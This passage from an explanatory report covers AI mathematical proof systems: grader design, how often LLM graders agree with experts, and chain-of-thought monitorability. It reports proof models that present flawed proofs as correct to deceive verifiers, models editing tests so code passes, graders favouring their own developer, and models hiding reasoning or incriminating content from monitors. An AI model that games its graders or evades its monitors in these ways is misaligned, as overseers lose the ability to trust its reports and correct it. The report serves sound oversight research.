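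3. Three judges score what is left. Two follow a marking scheme, and one looks for errors without a scheme.
4. The lowest of the three scores becomes the reward.

If the judges give a proof 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, it earns the lowest score, 0.2, rather than the average, 0.63. A wrong proof therefore scores well only if all three judges rate it highly. MiniMax used more than one underlying model as a judge, which should reduce shared mistakes but cannot rule them out. The extra checks noticeably slowed the training.

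M3 also learned to grade proofs itself. To stop it from guessing verdicts, MiniMax based 70 per cent of the reward on describing the right errors and 30 per cent on the verdict. M3 then learned to repair proofs from these descriptions.

MaxProof, the search program that MiniMax built around M3, uses all of these abilities. It typically works like this:

1. M3 writes 32 proofs of the problem and checks each one four times.
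2. The program selects four promising but different proofs. M3 revises each in two ways, by repairing the faults it found and by trying a new route.
3. M3 checks the revisions, and the cycle repeats for up to ten rounds.
4. The search stops early only if at least two proofs pass every check, because one perfect score could be the grader's mistake.
5. A knockout between the best proofs decides which one to submit, with three votes on each pair.

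That comes to at most 112 proofs and about 450 checks. MiniMax found it especially valuable to tell the checker to separate what a proof says from what the checker has worked out for itself, since a capable checker may fill in a missing step without noticing.

With this search, M3 scored 35 on the 2025 Olympiad problems, up from 27 in single attempts, according to Engineer's Codex's *Generate, Critique, Repair*. The same trained model produced both scores, so the eight-point difference measures the effect of the search. Measuring how much M3 gained from the stricter grader in training would require comparing it with a version trained with the old grader.

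The final choice can still be wrong. On one problem from the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, M3 wrote a proof worth 6 points, but the knockout selected one worth 2.

### Checking the checker

A grader can also give the right score for the wrong reason. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek found this weakness in its own method, described in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025). Mathematicians scored a sample of proofs as 1 (complete), 0.5 (sound overall, with minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fundamentally flawed). DeepSeek then trained a language model, the verifier, to write a report on each proof and predict the mathematicians' score. If the verifier gave a flawed proof 0 but reported an error that wasn't there, it still earned the full reward.

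DeepSeek addressed this by training a second model to check the verifier's reports. Experts graded some of the reports, and the second model learned from those grades to judge whether the reported faults were real and justified the score. DeepSeek then trained the verifier to write good reports as well as give the right scores. The average quality of its reports, as measured by the second model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores. Part of the rise could be due to the verifier learning to satisfy the second model rather than writing better reports.

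The verifier's scores became the reward for a model that writes proofs. That model had a fault of its own. When it had to write a proof and assess it in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even if the verifier could easily find mistakes. Shao and colleagues therefore gave it credit for honest self-assessment:

```
reward = 0.76 × score of the proof + 0.24 × score of the self-assessment
```

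The effect is easiest to see in the extreme cases:

| What the model writes | Reward |
|---|---|
| A correct proof, with a sound assessment that it is correct | 1 |
| A wrong proof, with an accurate account of its faults | 0.24 |
| A wrong proof, with a claim that it is correct | 0 |
| A wrong proof that deceives the verifier, with a claim that it is correct | 1 |

The model now gets a higher reward for admitting a failure than for hiding it, as long as the verifier can detect the failure. When the verifier can't, the model gets the highest reward by presenting a flawed proof as correct.

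In the last two rounds of training, DeepSeek stopped using human labels for new proofs. Its software generated many reports on each proof and used the second-level checker to confirm any faults they identified. It labelled a proof correct if no fault was confirmed, then trained the next verifier on that label. The company's quality checks found that these labels agreed well with expert judgement. However, if the verifier never detected an error, the flawed proof would be labelled correct, and the next verifier would learn to miss the error too.

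On contest problems, the finished model starts with 64 proofs and writes 64 reports checking each one. It revises the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passes all 64 checks. Like the five checks in Huang and Yang's program, these catch errors that the model misses occasionally, but not an error that it always misses.

Shao and colleagues had mathematicians assess the highest-scoring proofs. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam contest, where the best human score was 90. The proofs that experts judged complete had passed all 64 checks, and on the other problems the model usually identified real faults in its own work. That is better evidence than a list of successes, because the grader also had to recognise failures.

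### How closely do graders agree with experts?

In early 2025 language models were poor at both writing and grading Olympiad proofs. Petrov and colleagues tested 11 of them on the USA Mathematical Olympiad, with two experts grading each solution. The best scored 30 per cent, and most scored less than 5 per cent. The models almost always claimed to have solved the problem, whereas human contestants usually know when they have failed.

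The researchers then gave the same solutions to three models, along with a marking scheme and a correct solution. The scores are out of 42:

| Solutions written by | Human experts | o3-mini as grader | Claude 3.7 as grader | o4-mini as grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 12.6 | 18.4 | 15.2 | 12.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | 19.6 | 19.3 | 13.8 |
| QwQ | 1.2 | 23.8 | 18.8 | 7.1 |
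| o3-mini | 0.9 | 19.5 | 17.1 | 11.1 |

The grader o3-mini gave its own solutions about 22 times as many points as the experts did. A developer couldn't have corrected its scores by subtracting a fixed amount, because it also ranked the models wrongly. It gave its highest score to QwQ, one of the weakest models, perhaps because QwQ's simple solutions were easy to follow. o4-mini's scores were closer to the experts', but it favoured solutions from OpenAI, its own developer, by 41 per cent.

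Google DeepMind put much more work into grading while preparing Deep Think for the 2025 Olympiad. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) describe IMO-Bench, three sets of tests that they say played a crucial role in that effort. One has 400 problems with short answers, another has 60 problems that require proofs, and the third has 1,000 solutions graded by human experts, which the team collected while testing its internal models.

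The team also built an automatic grader from Gemini 2.5 Pro, giving it a reference solution and grading guidelines for each problem. The average scores it gave 14 public models correlated closely with the experts' averages, at 0.96 on the basic problems and 0.93 on the advanced ones. (A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match.) Across 170 internal systems the correlation was 0.87.

Models did far worse at judging single proofs. They had to sort each of the 1,000 graded solutions into one of four categories: correct, almost correct, partial or incorrect. The best model, o3, chose the right category 54 per cent of the time, and the version of Deep Think that had won gold did so 50 per cent of the time. Guessing would have given about 25 per cent. Some of the models' mistakes were small, such as calling a correct proof almost correct.

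The results differ because the models sorting single proofs had no reference solution or guidelines, and because the correlations compare averages over 30 problems, in which errors can cancel out. If a grader gave half the proofs 2 points too many and the other half 2 points too few, its average would be right even though every grade was wrong. A developer could use such a grader to find out which of two models is better, but a mathematician could not use it to decide whether to believe a particular proof. Luong and colleagues used human experts for their main results and recommend the automatic grader only to supplement human checking.

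Neither they nor Luong and Lockhart say whether an automatic grader also supplied rewards during Deep Think's training. If one did, the exploitation that MiniMax saw could be a concern there too.

A more recent test suggests that the problem persisted in 2026, at least for some models. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, took correct solutions to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and planted errors in them, such as using a theorem without showing that it applies. This gave them 48 solutions that deserved a known range of scores. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than chance, and large disagreements count more than small ones:

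| Graders compared | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Two human experts | 0.76 |
| Models and experts, with a reference solution and marking scheme | Below 0.70 |
| Models and experts, with the problem and proof only | At most 0.53 |

The experts didn't always agree with each other either. They gave the same score 58 per cent of the time and were within one point 85 per cent of the time.

The study also tried asking each model for 16 grades and taking the most common one. Averaged over the models, this raised agreement by only about 5 per cent. It did almost nothing about generosity. With one set of instructions, a single grade from Gemini 3 Pro was 1.35 points too high on average, and the majority of 16 was 1.38 points too high. For Kimi K2.5, the figures were 2.24 and 2.15. Repeated grading removes random slips, but these models were making the same mistakes each time. (The settings also kept the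 16 grades similar, which limits what voting could achieve.)

### Full agreement on the 2026 Olympiad

The most favourable result comes from a stronger model. In July 2026 Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 on that year's Olympiad, without tools or a search program. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the grading. A language model wrote a marking scheme for each problem, and Anthropic checked the scheme against published solutions. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview then judged each proof separately, and a proof counted as correct only if all three accepted it.

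Opus 5 wrote four solutions to each of the six problems, and the panel accepted all 24. Human experts then graded the first solution to each problem, as Anthropic had specified in advance. All six received 7 out of 7.

This is a large change from early 2025, when the best model earned less than a third of the marks and a grader could multiply a score by 22. It is strong evidence that models now write much better proofs, but weaker evidence that they grade better, because the experts found no wrong proofs in their sample. A panel that accepted everything would have produced the same result. To find out how often the panel accepts wrong proofs, Anthropic would have had to give it some, as Ospanov and colleagues did with their models.

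Six proofs are also a small sample. If one in ten of the accepted proofs were wrong, there would still be a 53 per cent chance that all six were right. Two of the three judges came from Anthropic, which made Opus 5. o4-mini's preference for OpenAI's solutions is a reason to use judges from other developers, though there is no sign that the Anthropic judges were biased here.

A high success rate makes agreement easier, so almost any reasonable grader will look reliable when the model is as good at Olympiad problems as Opus 5. Suppose the fallible grader from the invented example graded a set of proofs of which 95 per cent were correct. More than 99 per cent of the proofs it accepted would be correct, even though it would still accept one in ten of the wrong ones.

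This advantage disappears on research problems. There may be no published solution to base a marking scheme on, and the tests by Ospanov and colleagues suggest that models grade much less well without one. Correct attempts may also be extremely rare. If only one attempt in 10,000 succeeds, even three independent graders with the error rates in the example would accept about 14 wrong proofs for every correct one. Experts would then have to read the accepted proofs, or someone would have to translate them into Lean.

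## Can people follow how each kind of system reasons?

A checker or grader judges a finished proof. To find out how a system arrived at it, people can look at the record of the attempt (a search tree or a chain of thought) and at the computation inside the network. Someone who can follow one of these three may not be able to follow the others. For example, a model can write a clear proof after hours of reasoning that nobody outside the company has seen. A search program can log every step it tried without recording a reason for any of them.

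### The finished proofs

Every line of a Lean proof has an exact meaning, but the proof can still be hard to follow. In the forum discussion that Meiburg joined on Harmonic's behalf, Lean users compared AlphaProof's 2024 proofs with the 2025 proofs. One found AlphaProof's hard to read and debug. Myers, who had judged AlphaProof's proofs for Google DeepMind, thought the newer ones were "a lot more readable", although they were much longer. Aristotle's proof of Problem 1 in 2025 is 96,000 characters long, while AlphaProof's proof of Problem 1 in 2024 is 6,400. The problems are different, but Aristotle's proof is also about twice as long as the longest solution in Mathlib's Olympiad archive.

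Some of the extra length helps the reader. Aristotle's proofs state many intermediate claims with the keyword `have`, which works like "we now show that" in prose. Here is an invented example:

```
have h : Even (n * (n + 1)) := by exact?
```

The line states that the product of two consecutive whole numbers is even, so a reader can see what the proof has established so far. But it ends with the command `exact?`, which makes Lean search its library for a theorem that proves the statement. The text doesn't show which theorem that is, so a reader has to run Lean to find out why the step works. Lean users noticed such commands in Aristotle's published proofs, and Myers recalled that some of AlphaProof's contained a similar one, `hint`.

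Macbeth (2025), in slides on Lean proofs, recommends a style with only a few steps, each of which hands a precisely defined job to a standard algorithm. One example is a 1983 Olympiad problem about a triangle with sides a, b and c. Contestants had to prove that this expression is never negative:

```
a²b(a − b) + b²c(b − c) + c²a(c − a)
```

Macbeth starts from a different expression:

```
(a + b − c)(c + a − b)(c − a)² + (b + c − a)(a + b − c)(a − b)² + (c + a − b)(b + c − a)(b − c)²
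```

This expression can't be negative, because any two sides of a triangle add up to more than the third, and squares are never negative. A computer can confirm in one step that multiplying out the brackets gives twice the expression in the problem, so the reader only has to follow the idea. Macbeth says that people find this style hard to write but easy to read, and reports having seen few AI-written Lean proofs that use it.

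Proofs in ordinary language vary just as much. The Olympiad's graders found most of Gemini's proofs easy to follow, but Epoch AI called the style of OpenAI's model "oddly telegraphic". In Problem 3, the model had to show that an odd prime r cannot divide f(n). Its argument ends: "r^n divisible by r, difference -1 mod r, impossible. So cannot." The wording is strange, but the argument is standard for that step.

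Wei told Sequoia Capital that the style of the proofs was "a little atrocious", and that the small team had not worked very hard on readability. The researchers considered asking ChatGPT to rewrite the proofs, but published the originals to be transparent. This was better for anyone checking the result, because a rewrite might fill a gap or introduce a mistake, and someone would have to grade it again. Tidying a Lean proof is much less risky, since Lean can check the new version.

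### The record of an attempt

AlphaProof's search tree is a very detailed record, and anyone can rerun its tactics to see what each one does. But the tree is far too large for a person to read. Hubert and colleagues used 4,000 search cycles per attempt in some of their tests. At six tactics per cycle, that is about 24,000 tactics, which would take 400 hours to read at one a minute.

The record also doesn't show why AlphaProof made its choices. In the 2024 number theory problem, the key idea was to consider ab + 1. A full record would show when the policy first proposed a tactic containing that expression, and how the value function rated the resulting position. If the estimated number of remaining steps fell from 20 to 9, say, we would know that the network rated the new position much more highly, but not why. The value function produces a probability for each possible range of steps, so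 its output also indicates how uncertain the estimate is, but doesn't include the reasons for it.

The finished proof contains ab + 1 but doesn't show how AlphaProof came up with that expression either. The comments that Lean experts added afterwards don't explain it.

A chain of thought gives reasons, though they may not be the real ones. People can still learn from the text, even if the mathematics is beyond them. Brown told Sequoia Capital that he couldn't understand the Olympiad proofs but could follow how confident the model seemed. It often wrote "good" when its work was apparently going well and used a lot of question marks when it wasn't.

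This matters for oversight because a mathematician checking a proof has to understand every step, but someone watching for signs of trouble, such as cheating, may only need to notice one sentence about it. Brown's account is an impression rather than a measurement, but OpenAI could test it by comparing how often words like "good" appear in correct and incorrect attempts.

Outsiders cannot make that comparison, because the developers of the 2025 systems published their proofs without the reasoning behind them:

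| System | What it produces while working | What its developer published |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof | Tactics, proof states and value estimates | Lean proofs, with comments by experts |
| Gemini Deep Think | Chains of thought | Proofs in prose |
| OpenAI's model | Chains of thought | Unedited proofs in prose |
| Aristotle | Informal plans, chains of thought, lemmas and a search tree | Lean proofs |

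### "No answer" on Problem 6

The missing reasoning would be especially useful for Problem 6, where OpenAI's model returned "no answer" instead of a false proof. Sheryl Hsu, who worked on the model with Wei and Brown, told Sequoia Capital that "Seems hard" had often appeared in its chain of thought for the problem. Those doubts at least matched the outcome. Brown also said that a Stanford mathematician had sent him the same research problem after each release of a reasoning model, and that the Olympiad model was the first to recognise that it couldn't solve it.

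Epoch AI finds OpenAI's account of Problem 6 plausible because language models are decent judges of competition proofs. But two examples are too few to show how reliably OpenAI's model admits failure, and Brown claimed only that it does so "more frequently" than earlier models.

To see why the rate matters, suppose a model attempts 100 problems and solves 60. If it always submits a proof, 40 per cent of its proofs are wrong. If it instead reports "no answer" on 30 of its 40 failures, it submits 70 proofs, of which 10, or about 14 per cent, are wrong. A mathematician using the model would need to know that second figure. It would also help to know how often the model gives up after finding a correct solution.

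The chain of thought might also show whether the model gave up or another part of OpenAI's system rejected its attempts. If the model gave up, it might still report failure when people use it without the rest of the system.

### A network that changes while it works

Neither a search tree nor a chain of thought shows the computation inside the network. Anyone examining AlphaProof must also choose which version of the network to study, because test-time reinforcement learning changes the weights while the system works on a hard problem.

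This affects audits, in which people examine a model before relying on it. An auditor might run the model on thousands of test problems or look inside the network for signs of unwanted behaviour. Hubert and colleagues say the extra training starts from the general model and produces a "specialist agent", so an audit of the general model would not cover the specialist that found the proof.

Google DeepMind could close the gap by saving each specialist's weights and auditing them separately, but this would add work for every hard problem. AlphaProof can also train on several hard problems at once, which would leave fewer specialists to audit, though each would have learned from a wider mix of problems. An audit after the attempt also could not prevent any harm the specialist had already done.

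*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), warns that future systems might keep updating their weights between sessions. AlphaProof and Aristotle already update theirs within a single problem. For AlphaProof this is a minor concern, because it can only write tactics and Lean checks the result. It would be much more serious in an assistant that sends emails or runs code.

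Neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind has reported any such training for its 2025 language model. If the weights stayed fixed, an audit before the contest would have examined the same network that competed. The audit would still have needed to include attempts lasting several hours, since short tests may not show how a model behaves during long attempts.

### How readable are chains of thought?

People can't yet read a network's internal computation reliably, so many researchers hope to rely on the chain of thought instead. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), including researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, made the case in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* four days before OpenAI announced its Olympiad score. They argued that models that reason in human language give people a unique opportunity to notice an intention to misbehave. They also warned that the method misses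 some misbehaviour and may be fragile, and asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it.

A model that has to make a program pass its tests might edit one of the tests, and the edit might look like routine maintenance. If the model writes in its chain of thought that changing the test is easier than fixing the program, a monitor can recognise the edit as cheating. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that reading the chain of thought can be far more effective than watching only a model's actions and outputs.

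Monitoring a model's written reasoning works only if the monitor can understand it. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, a 2025 study of 14 models, found that three of them (R1, R1-Zero and QwQ) often produced reasoning full of nonsensical phrases, random words and non-English characters. Their final answers were still coherent, so a clear answer is no evidence of clear reasoning. Claude models' reasoning was more legible. Among models trained in the same way, larger ones tended to be less legible, and legibility also fell on harder questions. Monitoring may therefore be least reliable on hard problems, where people most need it.

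Claude may have done better because its reinforcement learning started from clear examples and never moved far from them, or because Anthropic's training directly favoured readable text. If training rewarded readability, the text's clarity would be weaker evidence that it reflects the model's actual reasoning. Some researchers also doubt that R1 is as illegible as the study suggests, because the reasoning they see when they use it themselves is mostly clear.

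### Odd-looking reasoning can still be meaningful

Text that looks like nonsense may still help a model reach its answer. The study of 14 models tested this by cutting off the reasoning where it became illegible and making the models answer from the legible part. Accuracy fell by 53 per cent, which suggests that the illegible part had helped.

Hard-to-read text in a model's reasoning might have contributed to its answer in several ways. It might be shorthand. OpenAI's proof of Problem 3 refers to "Obs O", which stands for an earlier observation that f(n) divides nⁿ, and a reader who has seen that observation can easily understand it. A model might also give an ordinary word a new meaning during training, such as using "mirror" for any argument from symmetry, much as the wording of people's private notes drifts. A more worrying possibility is that the text contains a hidden code. It is also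 possible that the words don't matter, and the text helps only because each extra token gives the network more computation before it has to answer.

Different experiments would help to tell these apart:

| What the odd text might be | If researchers delete it | If they reword it in plain language | If they replace it with filler of the same length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorthand, or words with new meanings | Accuracy falls | Little change | Accuracy falls |
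| A hidden code | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls |
| Extra time to compute | Accuracy falls | Little change | Little change |
| A leftover habit from training | Little change | Little change | Little change |

The study deleted text by cutting it off. The fall in accuracy is evidence against the idea that all of the text was a leftover habit, but it fits the other three explanations. Rewording is harder than it looks in the table, because whoever rewords the text has to understand it.

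Shorthand is the most hopeful of these possibilities for a monitor, because someone could compile a glossary or train another model to translate it. If the text only gives the model time to compute, there is nothing to translate, and the useful reasoning happens inside the network.

### Reasoning that a model never writes down

By late 2026, models could do much more of their reasoning without writing it down. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied models' ability to solve problems without a chain of thought and their ability to control what a chain of thought contains. Both abilities make monitoring harder.

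The study found that models with lower perplexity after pre-training reasoned better without a chain of thought. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that always gives the correct next token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. Some changes to a network's design also improved this kind of reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase a model's control over its chain of thought. OpenAI calls the two abilities imperfect measures of monitorability, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent.

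This complicates Demski and Brandes's 2024 argument that reinforcement learning makes written reasoning less trustworthy. The finding about control partly supports them. But perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token, and they considered training for that relatively safe. Getting better at it also seems to let a model keep more of its reasoning hidden.

draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence of this link and calls on all the leading laboratories to publish their own figures. The post also mentions reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, a network that passes its internal state through the same layers several times. That would allow more computation before each word.

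In May 2026, Taylor and colleagues called the chain of thought the most informative signal available for monitoring, but warned that it was under significant pressure. By December, that pressure was visible in AISI's own tests. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the team had expected.

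The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models in the test could only solve problems that would take such a student up to about 6 minutes.

Olympiad contestants have an average of 90 minutes per problem. If the 2025 models resembled the earlier models in AISI's test, they could not have solved most Olympiad problems without writing out their reasoning. That is a good reason to think their chains of thought contained much of the reasoning that led to their answers, even if some sentences were misleading. This argument is less reassuring for GPT-6 Astra, which might solve an easier competition problem internally and then write steps that played no part in finding the answer.

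AISI also asked models to leave particular content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, but they still struggled to keep doing so over tens of thousands of words. Long attempts at hard problems may therefore continue to reveal things that short ones do not. AISI gave no figures for how often models leave content out in ordinary use, without explicit instructions to do so.

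OpenAI reports in its system card for GPT-6 Astra, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, that in a more direct test the model's chain of thought contained less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than earlier models' did.

Future models might stop reasoning in text. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* reports that experts disagree about whether designs that reason entirely in a network's internal state will replace today's. Such a model could still write a proof for Lean to check, but people would have no written reasoning to examine to learn how it found the proof.
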